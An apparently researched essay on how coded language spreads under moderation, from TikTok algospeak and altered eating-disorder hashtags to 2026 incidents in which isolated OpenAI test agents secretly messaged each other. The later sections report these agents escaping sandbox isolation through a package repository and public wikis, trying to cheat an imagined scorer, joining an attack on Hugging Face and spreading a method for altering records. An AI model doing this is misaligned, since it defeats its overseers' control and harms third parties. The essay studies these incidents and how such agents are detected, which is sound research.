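In the summer of 2022, three researchers interviewed 19 creators who had used algospeak on TikTok. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the creators used it mainly to reach their audience despite automated moderation they considered inconsistent and biased. Some had picked up their substitute words from other people's videos, and others had made up their own.

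The creators had also learned about the monitor in different ways. Nine said they found out by trial and error which subjects caused trouble, four had studied the platform's guidelines, and four had watched what happened to other creators. Even under one platform's moderation, they didn't all choose the same substitute for "sex". One used "seggs" and another used "shmex".

The interviews can't show how much of algospeak is common to everyone, because the researchers found participants by searching for terms that were already known. They collected 70 examples from news articles and social media, searched TikTok for videos that used them, and contacted 198 of the creators. This search would have missed anyone whose code was known only to a few friends.

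### Film recaps from 96 channels

Zhao measured actual usage by extracting the captions from 200,913 videos on 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels whose narrators retell films. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. He looked for one kind of algospeak, in which Latin letters that hint at the pronunciation replace Chinese characters. He checked candidates suggested by GPT-4o and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The results are a lower bound because he didn't count other kinds.

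About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained altered terms. Creators altered words about killing 5.5% of the time and words about money 1.1% of the time. Across all topics, Zhao's counts add up to about 90,000 altered uses out of 3.3 million, or 2.7%.

In every topic except ghosts, medicine and luxury, more than three quarters of the channels altered terms. Zhao takes this as a sign that creators share a belief about which subjects are risky, but he also found that they didn't always agree on which terms to alter. The agreement on topics may be weaker than these figures imply, because the channels averaged about 2,100 videos each. If one altered word is enough to count, a channel could be included for a topic even if it almost always wrote that topic's words normally.

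The captions don't show who copied whom. Identical spellings are weak evidence of copying here, because the method leaves few choices. Someone who replaces characters with their first letters can alter a two-character word in only three ways, by changing the first character, the second or both. Two people choosing at random would match a third of the time. Their choice of which words to alter is more informative, because there are thousands of candidates.

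Some of that choice may come from a published rule. China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and creators often altered words like "first" and "most". They altered such words 3.0% of the time in videos with an advertisement, and 2.2% of the time in videos without one that the same channels posted on the same day. They altered words about killing less often in videos with advertisements (3.6%) than in those without (6.5%). This suggests creators paid attention to where the law applied, much as bank customers respond to a reporting limit. But only 498 videos had advertisements, and creators also altered superlatives in ordinary film summaries, which the law doesn't cover.

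Creators could also have got their lists from the same software. Zhao restored the original words in a random 5% of the captions and ran the text through two commercial tools that creators use to check posts before publishing. Between them, the tools flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered. One tool also flagged unaltered words 947 times, and the other did so 3,116 times. If creators had followed either tool, the match should have been much closer. However, the mismatch doesn't show that creators misjudged Douyin, because neither tool is Douyin's own filter and the toolmakers may exaggerate risks to make their products look useful.

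### Hashtags that kept changing

Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied the aftermath in 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users responded with new spellings, and the variants multiplied. According to Zhao's summary of the study, the communities that adopted these variants grew even stronger.

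*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), a study of more than two million posts, reports that altered hashtag spellings became more common over time and moved further from the originals. Newcomers drove the change by using the most extreme spellings as they joined. Users did not settle on a single replacement, although they had a reason to. People search for hashtags to find each other's posts, so users who adopt a new spelling risk losing everyone who still searches for the old one.

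The steady drift fits users copying an existing variant and sometimes changing it a little more. If each user had altered the original tag separately, the variants should have stayed scattered around it. Likes may have encouraged the drift, since posts with more extreme spellings received more of them. But moderation could produce the same drift without any copying, if the platform blocked the variants closest to the original first and users separately moved to the next ones. Some "newcomers" may also have been banned users with new accounts, who already knew the community's habits. To separate these explanations, an investigator would need to know when the platform blocked each variant and which variants each user had already seen.

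### Shared strategies or shared words

Erynn Young argues in *@lgosp3@k* that TikTok users share strategies for disguising language more than they share a fixed set of coded words. Moderation changes, and a word that stays in use is easier to moderate, so users are better off with methods that can produce new words.

The many substitutes for "white" fit this claim. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun says that TikTok users refer to white people by naming all sorts of white objects, such as a blank document. Suppose writers choose at random among twenty such objects. They all use the same strategy, but any two of them name the same object only 5% of the time. Readers can still understand every substitute, because they only have to notice that the object is white. This differs from Lewis's signalling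 game, where a signal means nothing until the players have settled on a code.

Comparing agreement on strategies with agreement on words favors strategies. If every coded word belongs to one strategy, two people who use the same word also share a strategy, so agreement on strategies can never be lower than agreement on words. Broad categories also produce matches by chance. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that sorts TikTok users' methods into seven categories. Two people who each chose a category at random would match one time in seven.

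People also don't need to learn the strategies from each other. Hughes and colleagues note that the strategies resemble older wordplay, such as puns and rhyming slang. Users who grew up with the same wordplay could separately apply it to a new filter, which would make the strategies a shared prior. A fair test of Young's claim would compare people who expect moderation with people who are only playing with words, and measure agreement in both groups at the same level of detail.

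Some fixed words have also lasted longer than the claim suggests. "Unalive" has moved to other platforms, and "accountant" was already a code for "sex worker" before TikTok existed. Knowing that people replace one word with another isn't enough to work out the second meaning of "accountant" from its ordinary one, so readers have to learn it from someone or guess it from context.

The phrase "le dollar bean" shows how hard it can be to separate copying from invention. According to Calhoun, users wrote "lesbian" with a dollar sign, and TikTok's text-to-speech feature read it aloud as "le dollar bean". Anyone who typed the same spelling could have heard the same phrase, so several people may have discovered it separately because they used the same software. But the phrase became popular through a single video by a lesbian couple, which many people saw.

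### Understood by readers, missed by the filter

A coded word has to be common enough for readers to understand and rare enough for the filter to miss. How common depends on how easily a stranger can guess it. Suppose that a share $x$ of readers already know a word, and that a share $g$ of the others guess it correctly. Suppose also that the filter's chance of catching the word equals $x$, because its developers learn about words as other people do. The expected share of readers who receive and understand a message is then

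$$\left[x + g(1-x)\right](1-x).$$

| Readers who already know the word | Nobody else can guess it | 60% of the others can guess it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 19% | 53% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 75% | 19% | 23% |

A coded word that nobody can guess is useless when new and works best once half the readers know it, while one that most readers can guess works best at the start and gets steadily worse. So we should expect many short-lived forms when meanings are easy to guess and a few shared words when they aren't. The white objects and "accountant" fit this pattern. "Unalive" doesn't, because it is easy to guess but has survived for years in one form. Platforms may suppress it less consistently than we assumed in the model, or people may just like using it.

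Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) formalise the same trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They report that, for most kinds of alteration they tested on seven language models, heavier alteration reduced both detection and understanding.

The trade-off is harsher when the monitor can read almost as well as a person. Zhao, for instance, gave GPT-4o some examples and had it infer the original words. He still had to check its answers, and he needed context to tell whether one altered form meant "kill a person" or "dead person". But people reading the captions have to resolve the same ambiguity. A coded word that depends on context and common associations may be hidden from a simple keyword filter but fairly plain to a language model.

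### When the code becomes public

Twelve of the 19 TikTok creators had noticed the platform's moderation learning to recognise coded words. The researchers saw evidence of this themselves when three of the 70 terms they used to search for participants returned no videos, only a reminder of the platform's rules or a crisis helpline. TikTok had evidently connected those terms with their meanings.

Once a platform recognises coded words, users can replace them or stop labelling their posts with words. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later avoided hashtags and other written clues. Researchers who counted only coded hashtags would record a decline, even if the same people were still posting. Avoiding hashtags also makes it harder to reach strangers, who no longer have a tag to search for.

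A code can also fail because it becomes widely known, even if the filter doesn't change. After the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, people offering to help someone travel to another state for an abortion began to call the trip "camping". Hughes and colleagues quote Kari Nixon of Whitworth University, who told NBC News that a code is no longer a code if everybody is told what it is. Activists also objected that the coded posts were mostly for show and did less good than putting people in touch with established organisations.

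A word can remain a convention after it stops being covert. People who say "unalive" expect others to understand it, whether or not filters detect it. Hughes and colleagues note that some people might now consider it ordinary slang. Its popularity today is therefore poor evidence that it still evades filters.

Young warns that attention from journalists and researchers may prompt platforms to adapt, and that using coded words could then attract scrutiny instead of avoiding it.

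### A monitor that users imagine

Platforms don't publish a list of forbidden words, so users have to guess. Hughes and colleagues describe people who avoid related words as well as the obvious ones, just in case. Some even disguise words on sites that don't monitor text, such as Tumblr. One interviewed creator, who discussed abortion rights openly on TikTok, was surprised that others thought they needed a code for the subject.

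Douyin's vice president, Liang Li, has said that the need for substitutes such as "mi" for "money" is just a rumour. He says people believe it because so-called guides to Douyin list many supposedly sensitive words, and that the company's real restrictions apply only to online selling. Douyin has reasons to play down its moderation, so his statement doesn't settle what it suppresses. Either way, creators who read the same guides can end up altering the same words because they have picked up the same belief about the monitor, without copying any particular video.

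Such a belief can persist because people rarely test it, and a user who always disguises a word can't learn whether the ordinary word would have been removed. Hughes and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had disguised the word "drugs" in about five videos without having any of them removed. This doesn't show that the disguise worked, because if the platform removed one in ten videos that used the ordinary word, five such videos would all stay up 59% of the time.

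The belief may also concern a different platform from the one where the words appear. Zhao collected his videos from YouTube, but he thinks the creators altered their captions mainly for Chinese platforms and then posted the same videos both there and on YouTube. An investigator who compared the captions only with YouTube's rules would be checking the wrong monitor's rules. People who fear a severe penalty may also avoid a subject entirely, leaving no coded word to find. Zhao suggests this is why his dictionary contains so few politically sensitive terms.

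Some people alter words without a monitor in mind. Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, attribute this to imitation among TikTok users, which spread the practice to posts at little risk of suppression. In those posts, users altered words to be creative, to comment on society or to show their political side. Copying can therefore make a practice common even where the original reason for it is missing.

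Agents can match more often when they share a mistaken belief about the monitor, and less often when their beliefs about it differ. In the earlier example of agents choosing among five options, two agents matched 56% of the time when a filter left only the last two options open. They would match just as often if all five were open but both wrongly believed that the first three were blocked. If neither believed this, they would match about 33% of the time, and if only one did, about 8%.

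AI agents that run on the same model may have similar beliefs about monitors before encountering one. The simulated social media users got a reason for each violation, so they had better information than people on TikTok often get. An experimenter could separate the effect of agents' beliefs from the effect of blocking by changing what the agents hear about a monitor while keeping the monitor the same. If the agents' choices became more alike after they heard about a filter that didn't exist, blocking couldn't be the cause.

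## Isolated AI agents that found each other in 2026

Most of the evidence on AI agents so far comes from experiments. In August and September 2026, investigators published records of two groups of OpenAI test agents. The agents in each group had started writing to each other, although the company meant to keep them apart, and came to share a meeting place and a set of habits. For some of these habits, the records show whether agents arrived at them separately or copied them.

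### A message board in a package repository

The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to attack a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The task is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. But all the sandboxes installed software from the same internal package repository.

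Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of these agents turned the repository into a message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave the three researchers about 1.2 million entries from the main board, mostly fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. The transcripts often show what an agent had read before it acted. The records of the spectrum auction lack this information, so we can't tell from them who copied whom.

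Three people spent six days at OpenAI studying the transcripts, which were far too long to read in that time, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search them. They report that the model made errors, some of which they didn't catch for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents on the board, and an internal research model was behind nearly all the rest. If the search missed an early example of a practice, a later agent that copied it could be mistaken for its inventor.

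### Founders who didn't know of each other

Agents had left messages in the repository before heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI erased those messages when it rebuilt the service, as *Deviant Machines* (2026) also recounts. The ExploitGym agents began running on the evening of 7 July. Some of them had set up a new board within about 20 hours, and they can't have got the idea from the erased messages.

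About five hours later, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started what became the main board. It didn't know about the existing board and used a different feature of the repository. Its reasoning shows that it had been looking for information that might help it cheat. It decided that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same repository, and realised that some might have the same task. It then posted a request for help.

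The founders therefore had the same idea in the same repository but put their boards in different places, so the idea alone would not have brought them together. PHASEONE10841 could see traces of other agents, so unlike players looking for a focal point, it didn't have to guess where strangers would go.

Most agents who joined later also had impossible tasks. They searched the repository for a way to cheat, which each could do without help, found the messages there, and immediately worked out how to post their own. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but its own post had apparently inspired them.

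An investigator could make the same mistake, because a few founders are enough to fill a board. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start a board without having seen one. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20000} \approx 0.86,$$

and the average number of founders is two. If a thousand other agents then join the boards they see, investigators will find a thousand agents behaving alike but only two discoveries.

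### Prefixes, mailboxes and signatures

Messages on the main board start with the letters "zz". PHASEONE10841's request for help began this way, and every agent that found the board could see the prefix. The messages that Wijk and colleagues quote from the earlier board don't have it, so the agents probably copied the prefix rather than sharing a habit of writing it.

The prefix looks more universal than it was because the investigators used it to find their data. They worked only with entries that started with "zz" and obtained most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used both the board and the prefix. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the other 18.8 million entries in that part of the repository and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. But agents also wrote to each other elsewhere, and a small group with its own style could be missing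 from the transcripts.

Agents may have invented mailboxes twice. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a directory called a mailbox and asked another to leave a reply there, but nobody did. About five hours later, a different agent found the main list too crowded and created an "inbox" for the same purpose. In its reasoning, it called this a new convention, and Wijk and colleagues believe it hadn't taken the idea from the failed mailbox. The different name supports their view, since an agent copying the idea would probably have kept "mailbox". However, the earlier agent had announced its mailbox on the board, so they can't rule out that the later one had seen it.

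An inbox is useful only if other agents know to look for it. Minutes after creating its own inbox, the second inventor tried to write to another agent's, found that there wasn't one, and posted its message on the main list instead. The other agent first used the new inbox about five hours later. Some hours after that, another agent opened an inbox that wasn't its own, noted in its reasoning that it would use this new convention, and created one for itself. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. By 13 July, agents had sent 19,504 messages that used mailboxes, and the practice may go back to just two inventions.

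Cryptographic signatures also spread on the board. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, an agent began signing its messages so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents posted public keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one of them copied the idea from the first signer. A method for altering records spread in the same way and appears in at least 96 transcripts.

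Contact also led agents to choose different names. Agents often named themselves after their tasks, so those with the same task tended towards the same name. When a second agent with PHASEONE10841's task reached the board, it kept "PHASEONE" but added a different ending to distinguish itself. Without the board, the two might have chosen the same name.

### A check that OpenAI hadn't built

The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags, but most didn't simply submit them. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI had not built this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had their flags accepted all along. *Deviant Machines* quotes OpenAI's description of the episode as "a failed metagame".

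This mistaken belief gave hundreds of agents a common purpose. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify why 100 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour, and it found that 97 wanted information about the scorer. These agents were responding to a monitor they had imagined, as people do when they avoid words that no filter blocks. Each agent could have picked up the belief on its own from the published paper, but agents also repeated it to newcomers on the board.

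The incident therefore reveals little about how agents converge when a real monitor reads their work. Agents could learn from which attempts a real monitor passed and which it blocked. The imagined scorer gave no feedback, so the agents had only each other's guesses to rely on. Even so, a few refused on ethical grounds to join the attack, though more than 90% of the agents active on the board during it took part.

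### Why separate agents had the same idea

The founders had no contact, but they probably shared a model as well as a type of task. They may also have learned the same habit in training. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training runs from May onwards. If training rewarded agents that found help this way, later instances could have started with the habit in their weights, and erasing the repository's messages would not have removed it.

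One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with others in certain cases, which could also explain their behaviour. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the incident, offers some crude support for this explanation. Agents asked others for help much more often when the experimenters added a line telling them they had been trained to collaborate effectively.

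Other experiments show that a small detail in the set-up can lead many agents to behave the same way. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents began coordinating on a shared message board after one configuration line listed it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that shared a workspace but didn't know others existed. One model's agents used each other's traces in all 50 trials. When the researchers removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, this happened in only 1 of 50. If OpenAI's agents had a similar line in their instructions, it could have led many of them to look in the same place.

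### Thousands of names on a German wiki

In September 2026, four researchers described another group of agents in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The researchers had found about 18,000 posts by these agents, mostly on DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. Murtuza (2026) reported in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* that the agents used more than 3,700 names. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

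Each agent had to answer five or six timed questions, one after another, by looking up figures on public statistics websites. The later questions were variations of the first, so an agent that had reached the fourth could help one still on the second. OpenAI let these agents read the web but meant to stop them from writing to it.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first test edits on a related site to 11 May and the first posts on DSEWiki to 24 May. A human moderator began deleting the posts on 2 June. Activity then rose sharply, with about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and stopped on 22 June apart from a short burst in early July.

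### A model in which agents only copy

The wiki kept every version of every page, so researchers can reconstruct what was visible before each edit. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used this record to study how much of the agents' behaviour copying could explain. After removing human accounts, they had 13,661 edits under 3,099 names. Many of these agents had only posted links, so the main analysis covers the 1,201 names that wrote at least once on a page about the test questions. Half of these names were active for two hours or less. OpenAI's system destroyed each sandbox after the last question, so an agent could pass something on to later agents only by leaving it on a page.

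To decide where to write, what to call itself and how to phrase its message, a newcomer could look at the page it had opened and at the feed, a list of the latest edits across the whole wiki. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents chose pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the last 100 lines of the feed, so a page that filled a fifth of those lines had about a one in five chance of being chosen next. Recent visibility mattered much more than the number of earlier visitors. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier visitors, a page with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. Among pages with similar visibility, having a few earlier visitors roughly doubled the chance, and having more made no further difference.

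Their model of page choice uses only this recency. When an agent writes on a page it hasn't written on before, it creates that page with probability 0.26, the rate in the data. Otherwise it picks one of the last 100 lines of the feed at random and writes on the page listed there. Each edit puts the page back at the top of the feed, so the next agent is more likely to pick it, and a few pages become crowded even though no agent prefers them. The table compares the model with the record.

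| Different names on a page | Share of pages, observed | Share of pages, model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

This fit is fairly strong evidence, because De Marzo and colleagues measured the 0.26 directly and didn't adjust it to match these shares.

The names fit a similar model. The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, such as "Open", "Agent" and "Scout", but only 256 different ones. In the model, a newcomer builds a name from three pieces. It copies each piece from one of the last 30 names, or with probability 0.07 invents a new one. The model produces 252 different pieces, and its most popular piece appears in 477 names, compared with 432 in the record. These two matches are weaker evidence than the page results, because the researchers chose 0.07 to produce them. The model also reproduces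 how common the other pieces were, which is a better test.

For wording, they studied 17 cases in which two forms did the same job, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. If a share $\rho$ of the uses on a page have form A, the next agent writes A with probability

$$P(A) = \mu_A + (1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho.$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the chance that an agent writes A when the page shows only B, and $\mu_B$ is the chance that it writes B when the page shows only A. Both measure the agents' own habits. Their sum averages 0.09 for names that agents coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon", and 0.28 for typing habits such as capital letters.

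The formula also implies how far separate wikis would converge. The share of A on a page stops drifting when the next use is as likely to be A as the page already suggests, which happens at

$$\rho^* = \frac{\mu_A}{\mu_A+\mu_B}.$$

With $\mu_A = 0.20$ and $\mu_B = 0.08$, $\rho^*$ is 71%, whichever form came first. Habits therefore determine where a page ends up, and copying only delays it, though the delay can be long. As a page grows from 10 uses to 100, an early departure from $\rho^*$ shrinks to about 53% of its original size for typing habits, but only to 82% for coined names. Two wikis with no contact would tend towards the same capitalization but could easily keep different coined names for as long as anyone used them.

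The same thing happened between pages of one wiki. When the most common form on a page differed from the most common form in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Two uses were more likely to agree if they were on the same page, by 19 percentage points in the record and 15 in the model. The agents therefore had many local customs instead of one common style. These differences need not have stopped them from understanding each other, since a reader can easily work out both "R4" and "#4".

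### Other explanations for the same pattern

Agents with the same question would have visited the same pages even if they copied nobody. If a fifth of the agents running one afternoon have a question about construction wages, pages on that topic will fill about a fifth of the feed, and the next agent will have a one in five chance of needing them. This produces the proportional pattern without any copying. It also explains why recent visibility mattered more than past popularity, since the feed shows which questions agents are currently working on. The page model ignores what a page is about, so its good fit doesn't rule out this explanation.

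Names have a similar problem. "OECD" became a popular part of names on 20 June, which De Marzo and colleagues treat as a passing fashion, but agents may have taken it from their tasks. Some of the questions came from the OECD, an international organisation that publishes statistics.

The results on wording are harder to explain this way. Agents that had used one near-synonym and then wrote on a page that favoured the other switched 77% of the time, although their task had presumably stayed the same. De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody logged what the agents read. They also acknowledge that names don't always identify a single agent, because some agents renamed themselves and some shared generic names.

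Statistical tests can also find coordination where there is none. Murtuza first looked for pairs of edits made on the same page within a short time and tested whether they came from different agents unusually often. The result was highly significant, but only because his program had already discarded every pair by the same agent, leaving 2,286,667 pairs by different agents. After he fixed this, the result reversed, and edits close together came from the same agent more often than expected by chance. He counted 4,320 revisions that relayed information, so the agents did communicate, but each agent also made several edits within an hour or two, which hid the pattern he was looking for.

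An experiment can separate habits from copying more clearly. In the simulation by Tan and colleagues, copies of a model took the same quiz, and for each question half of them had the answer in their private notes. The rules forbade sharing. All the copies could write on a wiki, but it had no search or list of pages, so they could read a page only by typing its exact title. Two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same title with probability 0.30, and two copies of Gemma 3 27B with probability 0.64. A copy of Qwen3-8B and a copy of Gemma 3 27B chose the same title with probability 0.054.

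A copy needed only one match to get an answer, just as a board needs only one founder, so sharing became more common in larger groups. Averaged over five models, copies obtained 17% of their missing answers from others in groups of two and 56% in groups of 128. Predictions based on pairs were off by a median of 2 percentage points in groups of up to 16, but most models shared more than predicted in larger groups. To test whether copying explained the extra sharing in Gemma, Tan and colleagues took a page from a game with 64 copies and showed it to copies playing in pairs. Their rate of posting answers rose from 20% to 63%. The agents in both incidents came from other models, but the experiment shows that a crowded page can itself cause others to join in.

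### How did the agents choose that wiki?

De Marzo and colleagues begin with agents that were already on the wiki. Copying from the wiki can't explain how agents first reached it, and 505 new names appeared there on 16 June alone. Willison calls it an open question why the agents chose this wiki, and Tan and colleagues describe the route there as "still unknown".

Willison suggests that the agents may have learned about the wiki in training. If agents in one training run happened to do well by using it, that run could have stored the site in the model's weights, and later agents would have known where to go. Hundreds of agents could then have arrived because of a single discovery. He has no direct evidence for this, and Murtuza notes that the people who discovered the activity aren't sure whether the tasks were part of training or of an evaluation.

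Or the agents may have had the same kind of site in mind. While searching for signs of agents online, the discoverers asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, what kinds of software such agents might be able to post on. Its answer included early wikis. When they asked for well-known examples, it listed UseModWiki, the software that DSEWiki runs on, second among wikis. This suggests that models from different companies associate the same software with the same problem, though the question had already narrowed the possible answers a great deal. Because many websites run UseModWiki, the answer helps explain why agents looked for such wikis but not why so many chose DSEWiki.

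Agents could also have followed links from other sites, or typed similar queries into a search engine and received the same results. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What OpenAI's records should show |
|---|---|
| Training stored the site | New agents go straight to the wiki, and a copy without web access can name it |
| Agents had the same idea about software | Agents name UseModWiki first, then try several sites that run it |
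| Agents followed links or search results | Agents reach the wiki from another page and can't name it beforehand |

The test edits in May on one of UseModWiki's own pages fit the software explanation, but they don't rule out the others, because one agent's search could have become a later agent's training data.

The agents didn't all go to DSEWiki either. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, quotes one of the discoverers as saying that the agents "tried a variety of venues". They made about 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki and exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. An agent that posts where nobody else looks leaves one message and gets no reply, while a site with a few active users attracts more. The crowd on DSEWiki may therefore have grown from a small lead, as conventions did in the naming game, even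 if most agents didn't favour it from the start.

### Finding agents by their phrases

Shared habits also made the agents easier to find. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had his own AI agent use the wiki data to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours of the first report, he was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. A group of volunteers later traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and other researchers haven't confirmed many of them.

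The method works whether the agents copied the phrases or produced them by habit. But like the search for TikTok creators by known coded words, it misses anyone who uses other words, so its results can't show how alike agents are in general. The names are also weak evidence of origin, because copies of one model may choose similar names on unrelated sites, and anyone can write "OpenAI" in a username.

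Murtuza first used general words such as "message", "reply" and "contact" to search for messages between agents, and found 33. After reading samples, he added the agents' own terms, including "relay", "cohort" and "timer", and found 4,320. His first search missed most of the messages because the agents had developed their own jargon, though not to hide anything.

### Hidden places and readable messages

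Neither group seems to have developed a covert convention in the strict sense. The agents wrote mostly in abbreviated English, which people could follow once they knew the context. They encoded files mainly to send them in pieces. OpenAI had overlooked the place where the agents wrote. In the July incident, agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people.

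There is also less independent evidence than the large numbers suggest. About 95% of the agents on the July board were instances of one model, and all of them were taking the same benchmark. The wiki agents came from the same company in the same months and were doing the same type of task. The two incidents may have a common origin in training, so they aren't two separate demonstrations that unrelated agents find each other.

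A commenter in Expertium's thread on the forum LessWrong argued that this could change if developers keep closing readable channels, because agents may eventually find it easier to hide messages in innocent-looking text than to find another place to write openly. The commenter thought this unlikely if people only closed a channel now and then, but pointed out that OpenAI now uses automated monitors on all its training runs, which can catch far more attempts. The commenter also saw reasons not to worry too much yet. So far, agents have responded to closed channels by writing in plain text again. After OpenAI erased the repository's messages, the next group of agents did so within a day of starting their tasks. In at least 62 cases on the German wiki, agents recreated pages that the moderator had deleted.
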